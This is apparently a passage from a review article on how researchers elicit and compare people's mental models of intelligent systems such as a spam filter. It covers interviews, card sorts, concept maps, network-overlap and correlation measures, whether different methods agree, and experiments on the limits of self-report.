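# Eliciting users' mental models of intelligent systems: what people can report and whether different methods agree

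## What a mental model is and how it is elicited

A mental model is a person's understanding of how a system works. People use it to explain what the system has done and to predict what it will do next. Researchers who study how people use machines borrowed the idea from cognitive psychology. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the literature on explaining AI to its users, a good mental model helps a person interpret, predict and mentally simulate a system, and understand its limits.

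Psychologists use the term "mental model" in two ways. It can mean long-term knowledge about some domain, such as electricity or home heating, or, in Philip Johnson-Laird's theory, a temporary representation that people build in working memory to solve a logic problem (Gentner, 2002, *Mental Models, Psychology of*). Research on how people understand machines mostly concerns long-term knowledge.

Researchers infer a mental model from what people say, rate, draw, sort or do, because no instrument can measure it directly. Elicitation means getting a person to express their mental model in a form others can examine.

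### The system, the designer's account, the user's model and the researcher's model

Suppose an email spam filter gives each incoming message a score based on its wording, its links, the sender's record and the messages the user has previously marked as spam or moved out of the junk folder. Messages that score above a threshold go to junk. Dana, a user who has had her account for ten years, has never read about how filters work. She thinks the filter keeps a list of forbidden words, such as "free" and "winner", and always lets through messages from people in her address book.

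Norman (1983), in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, distinguishes four things and gives each a symbol. The target system, *t*, is the filter code running on the mail provider's servers. The conceptual model, C(*t*), is an account of the filter that engineers, designers or teachers try to make accurate, consistent and complete, such as the description of scores and thresholds above. M(*t*) is Dana's mental model, with its word list and safe address book. C(M(*t*)) is a researcher's model of that mental model, written down after studying Dana.

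Any of these can differ from the others. The engineer's account can be out of date. Dana's model already differs from it, since a message from a friend's hijacked account might well end up in junk. The difference that matters most for elicitation is between M(*t*) and C(M(*t*)). If the researcher notes "Dana believes the filter uses a word list", that may be a settled belief of Dana's, or she may have said it only because the researcher asked about words.

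Norman advised researchers to study users through experiments and observation, and he set requirements for the model the researcher builds. The researcher's model should contain the user's relevant beliefs about the system. Its observable states should correspond to things about the system that people can observe. It should also include enough about human information processing to show how the user gets from the mental model to a prediction, because the purpose of a mental model is to let a person "run" it in their head.

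Norman watched people solve arithmetic problems on hand-held calculators while they thought aloud, and questioned them afterwards. All of them were reasonably experienced, yet they pressed the clear button several times before a new problem, even on machines that needed no clearing. This made some sense, because one rule served for every calculator and nobody had to remember which machine needed what. Some users also pressed ENTER more often than necessary, knew it, and put it down to superstition. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete, unstable, "unscientific" and without firm boundaries, that people can run them only to a limited degree, and that people will do extra physical work to save themselves mental work.

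Some of the confusion in the literature comes from papers that do not state whose model they mean or what it is a model of, as the US National Academies report *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* points out. Dana may know about the task (keeping junk out of the inbox), the interface (which button does what) or the architecture (how the filter stores and processes data). An account of her knowledge is descriptive if a researcher is describing what she does know, and prescriptive if a designer is specifying what she should know. The report also defines "mental model" more narrowly than most. To have one, a person must be able to try out an action mentally and see what would follow, so memorising a sequence of key presses is not enough. The report left open whether people really have such models, because most of the evidence came from people's own statements, which could be rationalisations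 after the fact.

### Functional and structural models

*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), a study of a music recommender, distinguishes two main kinds of mental model. A functional model is knowledge of how a system behaves and how to use it. A structural model is knowledge of the system's parts and how they produce that behaviour. With her functional model, Dana knows that pressing "not spam" brings a message back, that similar messages then tend to arrive safely, and that she should look in the junk folder when a message she expected is missing. With a structural model, she would also know about the score, what goes into it, and the threshold, and that her click changes how the filter weighs later messages.

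Either model is enough while everything works. But suppose the bank's emails start landing in junk although Dana has pressed "not spam" three times. With only a functional model, all she can do is press it again. If she knew that links and wording count too, she could suspect the bank's new email template. A calculator experiment by Halasz and Moran, described in the National Academies report, is consistent with this. One group of students learned step-by-step procedures, and another learned how the calculator's registers and stack worked. The groups performed identically on standard problems, but the second group did better on novel ones.

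But more structural knowledge does not always help people use a system better. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) showed 48 people one of two videos about an AI writing assistant. One video covered how to use it, and the other also explained how it worked. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar errors in the assistant's suggestions. People who saw the structural video understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but their cover letters contained more grammatical errors. Rismani and colleagues suspect that these people trusted the assistant too much.

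People also hold beliefs about machines that fit neither kind. Dana may picture the filter as a bouncer with a guest list, or feel that it dislikes her sister. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) reviewed 88 studies in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* and found that research on AI systems also uses such analogical and anthropomorphic models.

### Fragments that do not fit together

This sketch of Dana still makes her beliefs look too consistent. If someone asks her why a lottery scam went to junk, she will mention forbidden words. If they ask a day later why a shop's "free delivery" newsletter reached her inbox, she may say the filter has learned that she likes the shop. A fixed list of words is hard to reconcile with a filter that adapts to her, and she may never have noticed the inconsistency.

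Collins and Gentner (1987), in *How people construct mental models*, explain how such a patchwork can arise. People make sense of an unfamiliar system by analogy with familiar ones. Often no single analogy covers the whole system, so they divide it into parts and use a different analogy for each. A person thinking about evaporation, for instance, may picture water molecules as grains of sand, their escape into the air as a rocket leaving the earth, and humid air as a container that has filled up. Some people combine these analogies into a consistent model. Others end up with what Collins and Gentner call a pastiche model, made of many small analogies that each cover a small part of the system and do not quite agree. Gentner describes a novice who has one explanation for a towel drying in the sun and a completely different one for a puddle, and sees no connection between them.

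Leiser (2001), in *Scattered naive theories*, attributes this to how memory works. On his account, no process in long-term memory reconciles the beliefs stored there. People can compare beliefs only in working memory, which holds very little, so a contradiction can go unnoticed until a question brings both beliefs to mind at once. In one of his interviews, a person explains that you catch a cold by going out badly dressed and insists that germs are not the cause. Moments later, the same person comes up with the idea that the body is so busy keeping warm that germs get in. Asked whether they had always thought so, the person says no, they had just dressed warmly on cool nights and never considered the whole process.

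That answer is a problem for anyone who elicits mental models, because the interviewee put together the neat causal story during the interview. Leiser concludes that studying someone's "naive theory" of colds is inappropriate, because beliefs on such a topic do not form a unit in the mind. Even if this conclusion is too strong, when two methods give different pictures of Dana's model, one of them may be faulty, or each may have reached a different fragment.

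### Elicitation, representation and analysis

*Team mental models* (2000), a review of ways to measure what team members understand in common, treats eliciting, representing and analysing a mental model as separate steps. Elicitation produces raw material, such as recorded talk or cards sorted into piles. Representation gives this material a definite form, such as a list of propositions or a network. Analysis then scores that representation or compares it with another.

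Methods can differ at each step, so the same understanding can receive different scores. Suppose Dana says in an interview, "It looks at who sent it, and if it's someone I know, it lets it through." One researcher turns this into two propositions, *filter checks sender* and *known sender always passes*, and compares them with an engineer's list. The list contains the first but nothing like the second, so Dana scores one out of two. Another researcher counts only the concepts, finds "filter" and "sender" on the engineer's list, and gives Dana full marks.

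In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) break down an expert's explanation of a car's cruise control into ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions. They suggest calculating the percentage of each that also appears in a user's explanation, as a hint of how complete the user's model is. The National Academies report describes another representation, a network whose nodes are states of the system and whose links are the actions that lead from one state to the next. A researcher can compare the user's network with the real one to see what is missing.

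Three terms for judging the outcome are easy to confuse. *Accuracy* is how well an elicited model matches the real system or an expert's model. *Reliability* is how consistently a method gives the same result when someone repeats or rescores it. *Convergence* is agreement between the results of different methods applied to the same person's mental model. Methods can converge even when the person's model is wrong. For example, Dana's interview and card sort might both indicate that she thinks the filter uses a word list, when it doesn't.

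### Free verbal report

In their research workshop proposal, *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026) sort current methods into verbal accounts led by the researcher, verbal accounts led by the participant, structured judgements, and artefacts such as drawings. They warn that the methods rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes results hard to compare. In both kinds of verbal account, someone has to interpret what the participant says.

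In an interview, the researcher asks questions and the user answers freely. Asked how the filter decides, Dana might say that it "probably looks for dodgy words". The transcript records the beliefs she can put into words and her hesitations. Interviews let the researcher probe chosen parts of the model, so they depend heavily on the interviewer's skill, as Hoffman and colleagues note. Gentner describes interviews and questionnaires as a common first step. She adds that people often cannot fully articulate what they know, so many researchers follow up with another method.

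In a think-aloud, people say their thoughts while doing a task. Dana might go through her junk folder and remark, "Rubbish, rubbish... why is the dentist in here? Maybe it's the link." The transcript shows which messages her ideas are about, and it may contain things she would never have thought to mention in an interview. It does not cover matters that did not come up in that folder. Transcribing and coding the recordings takes a long time.

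In guided task reflection, users describe their understanding during or after a concrete task, with the help of a prompt such as a question or a replay. The researcher could play back a recording of Dana's clear-out, stop at the dentist's message and ask what she thinks happened there. Hoffman and colleagues suggest asking users to describe the system's major components or steps, and to say whether they can imagine situations in which it would go wrong. Dana's answers would include explanations of specific cases and a list of the failures she expects.

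In teach-back, Dana explains the filter as if she were teaching it to someone else. Her account is more connected, with an order and some causal links, and it has visible gaps where she gets stuck. But explaining something to oneself or to others improves one's understanding of it, as Hoffman and colleagues point out, so Dana may finish the session with a better model than she had at the start.

### Structured judgement

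Other methods produce answers that are easier to score but aren't in the user's own words. To collect relatedness ratings, a researcher picks a set of concepts and asks the user how closely each pair is related. Ten concepts make 45 pairs, so Dana would give 45 ratings. The researcher can turn these into a Pathfinder network by removing each direct link between two concepts that a shorter indirect path also connects.

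For example, Dana rates how related pairs of concepts are on a scale from 1 to 7. She gives "forbidden words" and "junk folder" a 6, "forbidden words" and "subject line" a 6, and "subject line" and "junk folder" a 3. Subtracting each rating from 8 gives distances of 2, 2 and 5. The route from "subject line" to "junk folder" through "forbidden words" has length 2 + 2 = 4, which is shorter than the direct link of 5, so the direct link is removed. The remaining network can be read as saying that subject lines matter because of the words in them, but it records only that Dana thinks the concepts are related, not *how*.

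Researchers can use questionnaires to ask about the system more directly. Kulesza and colleagues gave users of their music recommender six scenarios, each with a goal and four possible actions, and asked which action would best achieve the goal. To measure confidence, they also asked how many of the options the user could rule out. Each answer scored +1 if right and −1 if wrong, multiplied by a confidence value from 1 to 4, so totals could range from −24 (always sure and always wrong) to +24. A scenario for Dana might be that she wants the bank's letters to stop going to junk. In a simpler variant, users pick which of several explanations or diagrams comes closest to their own view. This is quick, but people can overestimate how well they understand a complex system, and picking a diagram does little to reveal that.

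In a prediction task, the user forecasts what the system will do in given cases. Dana predicts whether each of twenty test messages will go to the inbox or to junk. If she predicts junk for every strange message containing "free" and inbox for everything from her address book, however suspicious, her errors suggest the two beliefs behind them. Hoffman and colleagues recommend adding a confidence rating and asking the user to explain each prediction. The choice of cases also matters, since the researcher would learn almost nothing from a set of obvious scams.

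Gentner reports a study of electricity that used the same logic. Some people think of current as flowing water, others as a moving crowd. The water picture makes it easier to reason about combinations of batteries, and the crowd picture makes it easier to reason about resistors. People predicted more accurately for the circuits that suited their picture. Open "what-if" questions work similarly. Stephen Payne asked people to predict how bank machines would respond to various inputs and found that they held widely different beliefs about what information a bank card stores, according to UX Magazine.

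### Artefacts

Researchers can also ask users to make something, such as a drawing of how the system works. For the filter, Dana might sketch a gate, a guard and a sheet of paper with words on it. Drawings can bring out an analogy that she has never put into words, but the researcher still has to find out whether the guard means anything or was simply easy to draw.

A concept map is a diagram of concepts joined by labelled links. Dana's might run from "message" through "contains" to "forbidden word", and from there through "sends it to" to "junk folder". Each link reads as a proposition, so the researcher has little to do to turn the map into a representation of her mental model, and she can state causes and sequences as well as similarity. For card sorting, the researcher writes concepts on cards and Dana puts them into piles that seem to belong together. She might put "subject line", "capital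 letters" and "forbidden words" in one pile and "sender", "address book" and "not spam button" in another. The data are the piles, or a table of which cards were in the same pile. Sorting shows which concepts she groups but little about events or processes, so the researcher could not learn from these piles that Dana thinks the address book overrides the word list.

### Inference from behaviour

Sometimes researchers infer mental models from what people do instead of asking them. In the best-known case, Willett Kempton started with interviews and found that some people think a home thermostat works like a gas pedal, with a higher setting making the furnace work harder, while others correctly think it sets a target temperature. He then examined thermostat records from real households. Gentner reports that some families changed the setting twice a day, which fits the target view, while others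 adjusted it constantly and by large amounts, which makes sense only if the dial controls the rate of heating.

Laboratory researchers use finer-grained evidence, including response times, eye movements and the particular errors people make. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that a record of how someone plays a game with an AI can provide evidence of their mental model, alongside what they consciously report. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) had people work with machine translations of varying quality and used their behaviour and accuracy to judge how well they could predict where the system was likely to be wrong.

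For Dana, the data would be a log, which might show that she opens the junk folder every morning, retrieves only messages from people she knows, and never marks anything from her address book as spam. This fits her belief that messages from her address book are safe. It would also fit someone who has no theory of the filter but once missed a job offer and has checked the folder ever since. Researchers who study behaviour don't have to rely on what people can put into words, but several mental models, or none, can produce the same habit.

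### Two claims about elicitation

Robert Hoffman, Shane Mueller, Gary Klein and Jordan Litman surveyed these methods for developers of explainable AI, systems that give users some account of how they work. The developers needed a way to tell whether these accounts improved users' understanding. In the survey, Hoffman and colleagues made two general claims.

The first concerns self-report. People may not be able to tell a researcher everything about their understanding, and may not explain it well. But with "adequate scaffolding by some method of guided task reflection", they "can tell you how they understand an event or system" and describe the concepts and principles involved. Scaffolding here means a structure that helps people put their reasoning into words, such as probe questions just after a task.

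Hoffman and colleagues also claim that there is enough evidence to conclude that "different methods for eliciting mental models can converge", citing Evans and colleagues (2001) and van der Veer and Melguizo (2003). They advise researchers to use more than one method, because performance on one type of task might not align with performance on another.

The same four researchers repeated both claims in a later journal article, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), in nearly the same words and with the same two citations for convergence.

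## How agreement between methods is measured

Hoffman and colleagues' claim that different methods can converge doesn't specify what the methods should agree about, or how closely. If Dana's interview and her card sort agree to some extent, both may reflect her own understanding of the spam filter. But most people know roughly the same things about email, so her interview might agree just as well with a stranger's card sort.

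### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists who test personality and ability face the same difficulty. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) advised them to measure several traits, each with several methods, and to put all the correlations in one table. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Measures have convergent validity when different methods agree about the same trait, and discriminant validity when measures of different traits agree less.

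Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. Scores for the same trait from two methods should correlate clearly above zero. That correlation should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, and higher than those between different traits measured by the same method. The traits should also be related to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used.

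Real tests often failed. In 1934 Kelley and Krey measured schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and "school drive" with classmates' ratings and a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of different traits correlated between 0.63 and 0.78, but ratings and word-test scores meant to measure the same trait correlated only between 0.10 and 0.16. Someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are honest. Together, these correlations suggest that the scores depended mostly on the method.

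For mental models, the person can take the place of the trait. Two measures of one person's model should agree more than measures of different people's models do. Suppose another user, Omar, also rates and sorts the filter concepts, and Dana's ratings correlate at 0.50 with her own card sort. If her ratings also correlate at 0.45 with Omar's card sort, nearly all of the agreement comes from things the two users have in common. If her ratings correlate at 0.60 with Omar's ratings, the choice of method affects the result more than the choice of person.

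Campbell and Fiske regarded the independence of methods as a matter of degree, with reliability (agreement between measures that are as similar as possible) at one end and validity (agreement between measures that are as different as possible) at the other. Agreement between two researchers who score the same interview transcript is close to the reliability end. Agreement between an interview and a log of the person's clicks would be better evidence of validity, because those methods differ much more.

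Disagreement between methods is harder to interpret than agreement. *Measuring Team Knowledge* (Cooke, Salas and colleagues, 2000) describes the "differential access hypothesis", which holds that different methods elicit different types of knowledge. If so, a user's card sort and interview could disagree even though both methods work well. A researcher could test the card sort by asking the user to repeat it a week later. If the user's two sorts resemble each other more than they resemble other users' sorts, the method measures something stable about that user, even if the results differ from the interview.

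### Four kinds of agreement

Methods can agree on which concepts a person uses, how those concepts are linked, who has the more accurate model, or what people will do, but agreement on one of these doesn't guarantee agreement on the others.

Dana might mention the address book, forbidden words and the junk folder in both an interview and a concept map. In the interview, she says the address book overrides the word list, so a friend's message containing "winner" gets through. In her map, every message containing a forbidden word goes to junk. The interview and map contain the same concepts, but the links between those concepts imply opposite answers about the friend's message.

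Suppose that interviews credit Dana, Omar and a third user, Priya, with two, five and eight of an engineer's ten propositions. In a prediction task with twenty messages, they get nine, twelve and seventeen right. Both methods rank the three users in the same order. But we can't tell from the prediction scores which propositions anyone believes, and two people can be equally accurate while making different mistakes. Two methods might also recover almost identical models and still rank people differently. If everyone has about the same number of correct links, a single wrongly recorded link is enough to change the order.

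Agreement about behaviour is an even looser standard. Dana's habit of checking her junk folder could have reflected any of several beliefs, or none. Researchers should also be cautious about using performance as the yardstick, for a statistical reason. Two scores that each correlate at 0.50 with how well people manage their email can correlate with each other anywhere from −0.50 to 1, because each might predict a different part of the performance.

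### A high correlation that misses a link

Suppose Omar rates how closely each pair of four concepts is related, on a scale from 1 to 7, and then sorts them into piles. The concepts are forbidden words (A), the subject line (B), the junk folder (C) and the "not spam" button (D). He puts A and B in one pile because they are parts of a message, and C and D in another because he clicks on them. The researcher codes each pair as 1 if both concepts are in the same pile and 0 otherwise.

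| Pair | Rating | Same pile |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 6 | 1 |
| A–C | 5 | 0 |
| A–D | 2 | 0 |
| B–C | 3 | 0 |
| B–D | 2 | 0 |
| C–D | 6 | 1 |

To calculate the correlation, the researcher first subtracts the average from each score. The ratings average 4, so their deviations are 2, 1, −2, −1, −2 and 2. The sort codes average 1/3, so their deviations are 2/3 for the two pairs that share a pile and −1/3 for the other four. Multiplying the two deviations for each pair and adding the products gives 4. The squared deviations sum to 18 for the ratings and 4/3 for the sort. The correlation is therefore 4 / √(18 × 4/3) = 4 / √24, or about 0.82.

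That is a strong correlation, and no other way of sorting these four cards would produce a higher one. Yet the sort omits the link between A and C, forbidden words and the junk folder. Omar rated that link 5 because his whole theory of the filter is that forbidden words send messages to the junk folder. The sort scores the pair 0, the same as forbidden words and the "not spam" button, which he rated 2. Each card can be in only one pile, so a concept that connects two groups loses its links to one of them.

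### The ceiling that unreliability sets

Low correlations can also mislead, because no method is perfectly reliable. If Omar's ratings would come out somewhat differently tomorrow, they can't agree perfectly with anything today. Under the usual assumption that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, the effect follows a simple formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

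If one method has a reliability of 0.70 and the other 0.60, the highest correlation the researcher could expect is √(0.70 × 0.60), or about 0.65, even if both methods measured exactly the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.20 then implies a true correlation of 0.20 / 0.65, or about 0.31, which is still weak.

The schoolchildren's scores still agree poorly after the same calculation. The classmates' ratings of courtesy had a reliability of 0.82, but the word test's reliability was only 0.28, so the ceiling was 0.48. The calculation raises the observed correlation from 0.13 to 0.27, still far below the 0.74 between classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty.

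Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, criticise the original Campbell-Fiske approach because observed correlations mix true relationships with measurement error. They keep its logic but first fit a statistical model that estimates each trait from several questions, then compare the error-corrected correlations. They demonstrated this method on data from 18,047 people, but studies of mental models are usually far too small for it. With 28 participants, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.20 runs from about −0.19 to 0.53. Dividing by the ceiling of 0.65 widens the interval to between −0.29 and 0.82, so the true agreement could be anything from slightly negative to very strong.

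A researcher who estimates reliability by testing people twice will count any real change in their models as unreliability. If Dana learned something by explaining the filter in the first session, the estimated reliability will be too low for correcting the correlation, and the corrected correlation will be too high.

### Comparing networks

Researchers often turn ratings into a Pathfinder network before comparing them. As Kim (2012) describes in *Assessment Technologies for Adaptive Instruction*, two settings, *q* and *r*, determine whether an indirect path is short enough to replace a direct link. The *q* setting limits how many links an indirect path may have, and *r* determines how the lengths of those links combine. A path's length is the sum of its links' lengths when *r* is 1, and the length of its longest link when *r* is infinite.

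Subtracting Omar's ratings from 8 gives distances of 2 for A–B, 3 for A–C, 6 for A–D, 5 for B–C, 6 for B–D and 2 for C–D. With *r* at 1, Pathfinder keeps five of the six links. It removes A–D because the path through C is shorter, at 3 + 2 = 5. It keeps B–C because the path through A is also 5, and B–D because the shortest detour is 7.

When *r* is infinite, the indirect path from B to C through A has a length of 3, so the B–C link is removed. The A–D and B–D links are also removed because each pair has an indirect path whose longest link is 3. The remaining links form a chain from B to A to C to D.

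Researchers usually score the overlap between two networks by dividing the number of links the networks share by the number of different links in either. Omar's card sort makes a network with two links, A–B and C–D. Its overlap with the three-link chain is 2/3, or 0.67, and its overlap with the five-link network is 2/5, or 0.40. So the same ratings and the same card sort agree at 0.82, 0.67 or 0.40, depending on the calculation.

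Some overlap will occur by chance, especially in small networks. If someone placed two links at random among the six possible pairs, both would match links in Omar's chain one time in five, and both would match links in the five-link network two times in three.

In an example from Cooke and colleagues, a pilot and a navigator each rate five flight concepts. The pilot's network has four links and the navigator's has seven. The networks share two of their nine distinct links, an overlap of 0.22. Cooke and colleagues put the probability of getting this value by chance at 0.30 and conclude that there is little evidence of similarity. But random networks of these sizes would share 2.8 links on average, so the pilot and navigator agree slightly less than expected by chance. The correlation between their original ratings, −0.22, also indicates mild disagreement. An overlap score can't go below zero,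 so it is easy to mistake this disagreement for mild agreement.

### Two causal maps with six different scores

If an interview and a card sort disagree, the person may have expressed different things on the two occasions. This complicates studies such as Evans and colleagues (2001), which used several methods on the same people. Other researchers have analysed a single set of material in more than one way, so any disagreement must come from the analysis.

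In *What's in a mental model of a dynamic system*, Schaffernicht and Groesser (2009) compared two causal maps from a business strategy textbook, treating them as if they were the mental models of two readers. The arrows, or links, in such a map show which variables increase or reduce which others. Both maps describe how a firm's growth depends on its investment in capacity, but one has 8 variables and 11 links and the other has 13 variables and 17 links. After matching variables with the same meaning, such as "demand" and "customer orders", Schaffernicht and Groesser found 6 variables and 3 links in common.

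They then applied two methods from earlier research. The distance ratio divides the number of differences between two maps by the largest number possible, so 0 means the maps are identical. There were 22 differences out of a possible 203, which makes the maps look almost the same. The closeness method compares only links. The maps share three links, which are 27% of the links in the smaller map and 18% of those in the larger one, so by this method the maps are quite different.

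Researchers can also calculate closeness by comparing each map with a merged map containing every link from both. Schaffernicht and Groesser got 46% and 71% this way. They counted 24 links in the merged map, but their lists contain 25, and using 25 lowers the figures to 44% and 68%.

| Measure | Smaller map | Larger map |
|---|---|---|
| Distance ratio (0% = identical) | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Shared links, as a share of the map's own links | 27% | 18% |
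| Shared links, as a share of all links in either map | 12% | 12% |
| The map's links, as a share of the merged map | 44% | 68% |
| Shared variables, as a share of the map's own variables | 75% | 46% |
| Feedback loops that also appear in the other map | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Schaffernicht and Groesser say the gap arises because the distance ratio takes into account the variables and whether each link is positive or negative, while closeness ignores both. But the treatment of missing links probably matters at least as much. Fifteen variables allow 210 one-way links, and these two maps use only 25 between them. The distance ratio counts many of the missing links as agreement, so almost any two maps with few links will score as similar.

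The comparison with a merged map has a different flaw. Each map is part of the merged map, so it always overlaps with it. Two maps with 11 and 17 links and no links in common would score 39% and 61%, not much lower than the scores the two actual maps received.

Neither method deals with feedback loops, the closed chains of cause and effect that Schaffernicht and Groesser consider central to understanding such systems. In the smaller map, for instance, demand leads the firm to take action for growth, which creates more demand. The larger map has the same loop with more steps. All four named loops appear in both maps, so Schaffernicht and Groesser regard the maps as almost the same when compared by their loops. They point out that the distance ratio would barely change if a loop disappeared. The ratio can even fall when losing a loop makes the maps less alike. Deleting the arrow from growth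 action to demand in the smaller map would remove the growth loop, but the number of differences would fall from 22 to 21 because the larger map never had that arrow.

A 2016 conference paper, *Mental model comparison*, identifies two further ways in which this kind of count exaggerates differences, and proposes changes to the calculation to deal with both. The first occurs when one map has an extra step between two variables. Suppose Dana draws an arrow from "known sender" to "inbox", while Priya draws one from "known sender" to "low score" and another from "low score" to "inbox". Their maps share no links, even though both think that known senders help a message reach the inbox. The second occurs when two people connect the same variables in opposite directions, which the count treats as if one of them had seen no connection at all.

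Similar problems arise with real people's maps. McMaster University Library's *Mental models, cognitive maps, and quantitative analysis* describes a 2023 study by Haque and colleagues, who applied several network measures to the causal diagrams of 30 graduate students who had all analysed the same social and environmental problem. The measures gave inconsistent results and often failed to capture how the students' models varied.

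### Coders and software on the same diagrams

*Comparison of two analysis approaches for measuring externalized mental models* (Al-Diban and Ifenthaler, 2011) compared an analysis that relies on human coders with an automatic one. Twelve school students, aged about 15, drew cause-and-effect diagrams to explain three physics problems and a problem about disease. In the first analysis, QFCA (qualitative and formal concept analysis), coders look for synonyms and metaphors and group them under general concepts before comparing the diagrams. The second, SMD (surface, matching, deep structure), is a program that counts the propositions in a diagram, measures its shape and calculates how similar its propositions are to an expert's.

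Ifenthaler gives the detailed results in a longer work that includes the study. All figures in the table are averages.

| Problem | QFCA: plausible propositions | SMD: similarity to expert's propositions (0 to 1) | Propositions counted by QFCA | Propositions counted by SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 51% | 0.010 | 6.8 | 14.3 |
| Crack experiment | 34% | 0.011 | 5.5 | 16.5 |
| Electrical effect of light | 29% | 0.024 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
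| Disease | 46% | 0.035 | 12.4 | 12.4 |

About half of what the students drew about rainbows was plausible by the standard of the expert model according to QFCA, but according to SMD their propositions had almost nothing in common with the expert's. The rainbow is also the problem the students understood best in the QFCA results and worst in the SMD results, although the SMD scores are all so close to zero that their order may mean little.

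A technical fault explains part of the disagreement. Al-Diban and Ifenthaler found that the drawing software had not exported the diagrams accurately, and SMD used the exported data while QFCA used the original diagrams. They describe the resulting differences as minimal, but SMD counted more than twice as many propositions as QFCA for the rainbow and three times as many for the crack experiment.

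The fault can't easily explain the drop from 46% to 3.5% on the disease problem, where both analyses counted 12.4 propositions per student. Much of that drop comes from the choice of what to divide by. The coders found that an average of 4.5 propositions matched the expert's 18, and the QFCA percentage appears to be a share of the student's own propositions. Dividing instead by all the different propositions in the student's and the expert's diagrams together, as in the overlap score for networks, gives about 4.5 / 25.9, or 17%. The rest of the drop probably comes from what counts as a match, since the coders could recognise an idea in different words.

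Low test-retest reliability is unlikely to explain the disagreement between methods. Ifenthaler reports that SMD's three main measures had test-retest reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.90 in earlier work. By the formula above, this would reduce a correlation with another method by a tenth at most. But a retest won't reveal errors that recur every time, such as a program's failure to recognise a synonym.

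### Three concept maps from each essay

Kim compared two programs that turn written answers into concept maps. Both analysed 28 texts about why the introduction of tablet computers had made little difference to teaching in a school. Most were by students in a course on educational technology, and seven were by professors. ALA-Reader searches each text for terms from a prepared list. T-MITOCAR doesn't use a list, but it requires texts of at least 350 words. As a benchmark, Kim extracted the concepts and relations from each text by hand, and a doctoral student checked them.

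The hand analysis found an average of 33 concepts per text, compared with 13 for T-MITOCAR and 5 for ALA-Reader. T-MITOCAR turned one student's essay into a map more complex than its map of the experts' agreed answer, while ALA-Reader found only two concepts in that essay.

By this standard, T-MITOCAR came closer to the hand analysis. But when Kim examined which texts had more concepts than others, ALA-Reader came closer. Its concept counts correlated with the hand counts at 0.73, compared with 0.17 for T-MITOCAR. ALA-Reader missed most of the concepts in almost every text, but it tended to find more in the texts that contained more. The correlation may depend heavily on a few texts, though. ALA-Reader found 23 concepts in one of them, far above its average of 5, and Kim notes that the unusually high counts came from experts' answers.

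Kim then scored every map against a reference map of 23 key concepts, developed in three rounds of consultation with the seven professors. The amount of agreement depended on what the score measured. Scores for using the same concepts as the reference map correlated at 0.82 between the hand analysis and ALA-Reader, 0.70 between the hand analysis and T-MITOCAR, and 0.52 between the two programs. Scores for identical propositions also agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.65. For size, the hand analysis correlated at 0.72 with ALA-Reader but only 0.09 with T-MITOCAR. For how far the map extended from end to end, it correlated at 0.41 with ALA-Reader and −0.22 with T-MITOCAR.

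Any of the three analyses would therefore give a teacher a broadly similar ranking of students by their use of the right concepts. However, the teacher could give a student quite different feedback on how extensive their understanding was, depending on the program.

Kim also checked where the professors ranked, since experts should come near the top. On the concept score, the hand analysis put all seven in the top eight, and ALA-Reader put them all in the top seven. T-MITOCAR ranked four of them twelfth or lower. These results support the hand analysis and ALA-Reader less strongly than they seem to, because the professors had helped to create the reference map, starting from their own answers to the same question, and ALA-Reader looked only for terms on a list fixed in advance. Both the map and the list gave the professors' choice of words an advantage unrelated to how well they understood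 the problem.

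## Experiments on the limits of self-report

Interviews, think-alouds and teach-back all assume that people can report something about their own minds. Psychologists have long argued about how much people can report, but much of that argument is about questions that mental-model researchers don't need to ask.

Suppose a researcher watches Dana rescue her dentist's message from the junk folder. The researcher could ask what she believes the filter does with messages like this one, which requires her to state a belief, or what she was thinking when she saw it, which requires her to remember her thoughts. The researcher could also ask what caused her to rescue it and leave the message below. To answer that, she has to know which of the many things on the screen and in her head led to her choice, and she may never have noticed it. The best-known evidence against self-report concerns the causes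 of people's own choices.

### Reporting what caused a choice

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when interviewers asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone said no when asked directly whether it could have had an effect.

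In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Some had learned the pair "ocean–moon", which the experimenters expected to make them think of "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Eight such word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but almost none gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. Even these reports matched the pairs' actual effects poorly. For some answers, nobody reported an influence, while for another, 2.44 times as many people reported an influence as had probably been influenced.

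Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses by judging what would plausibly cause a response of that kind, not by consulting a memory of the mental process. Someone who says "Tide" would therefore cite the brand's familiarity rather than a word pair about the ocean, which seems an implausible cause. On this account, people explain themselves correctly when the real cause is plausible, and an outsider with the same general knowledge should do just as well.

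Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested that prediction. They asked women to read a file about an applicant for a crisis counsellor job. Five details varied from file to file: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and was someone the reader expected to meet. The readers judged the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each judgement. Observers, who never saw a file, said how much such details would influence their own judgements.

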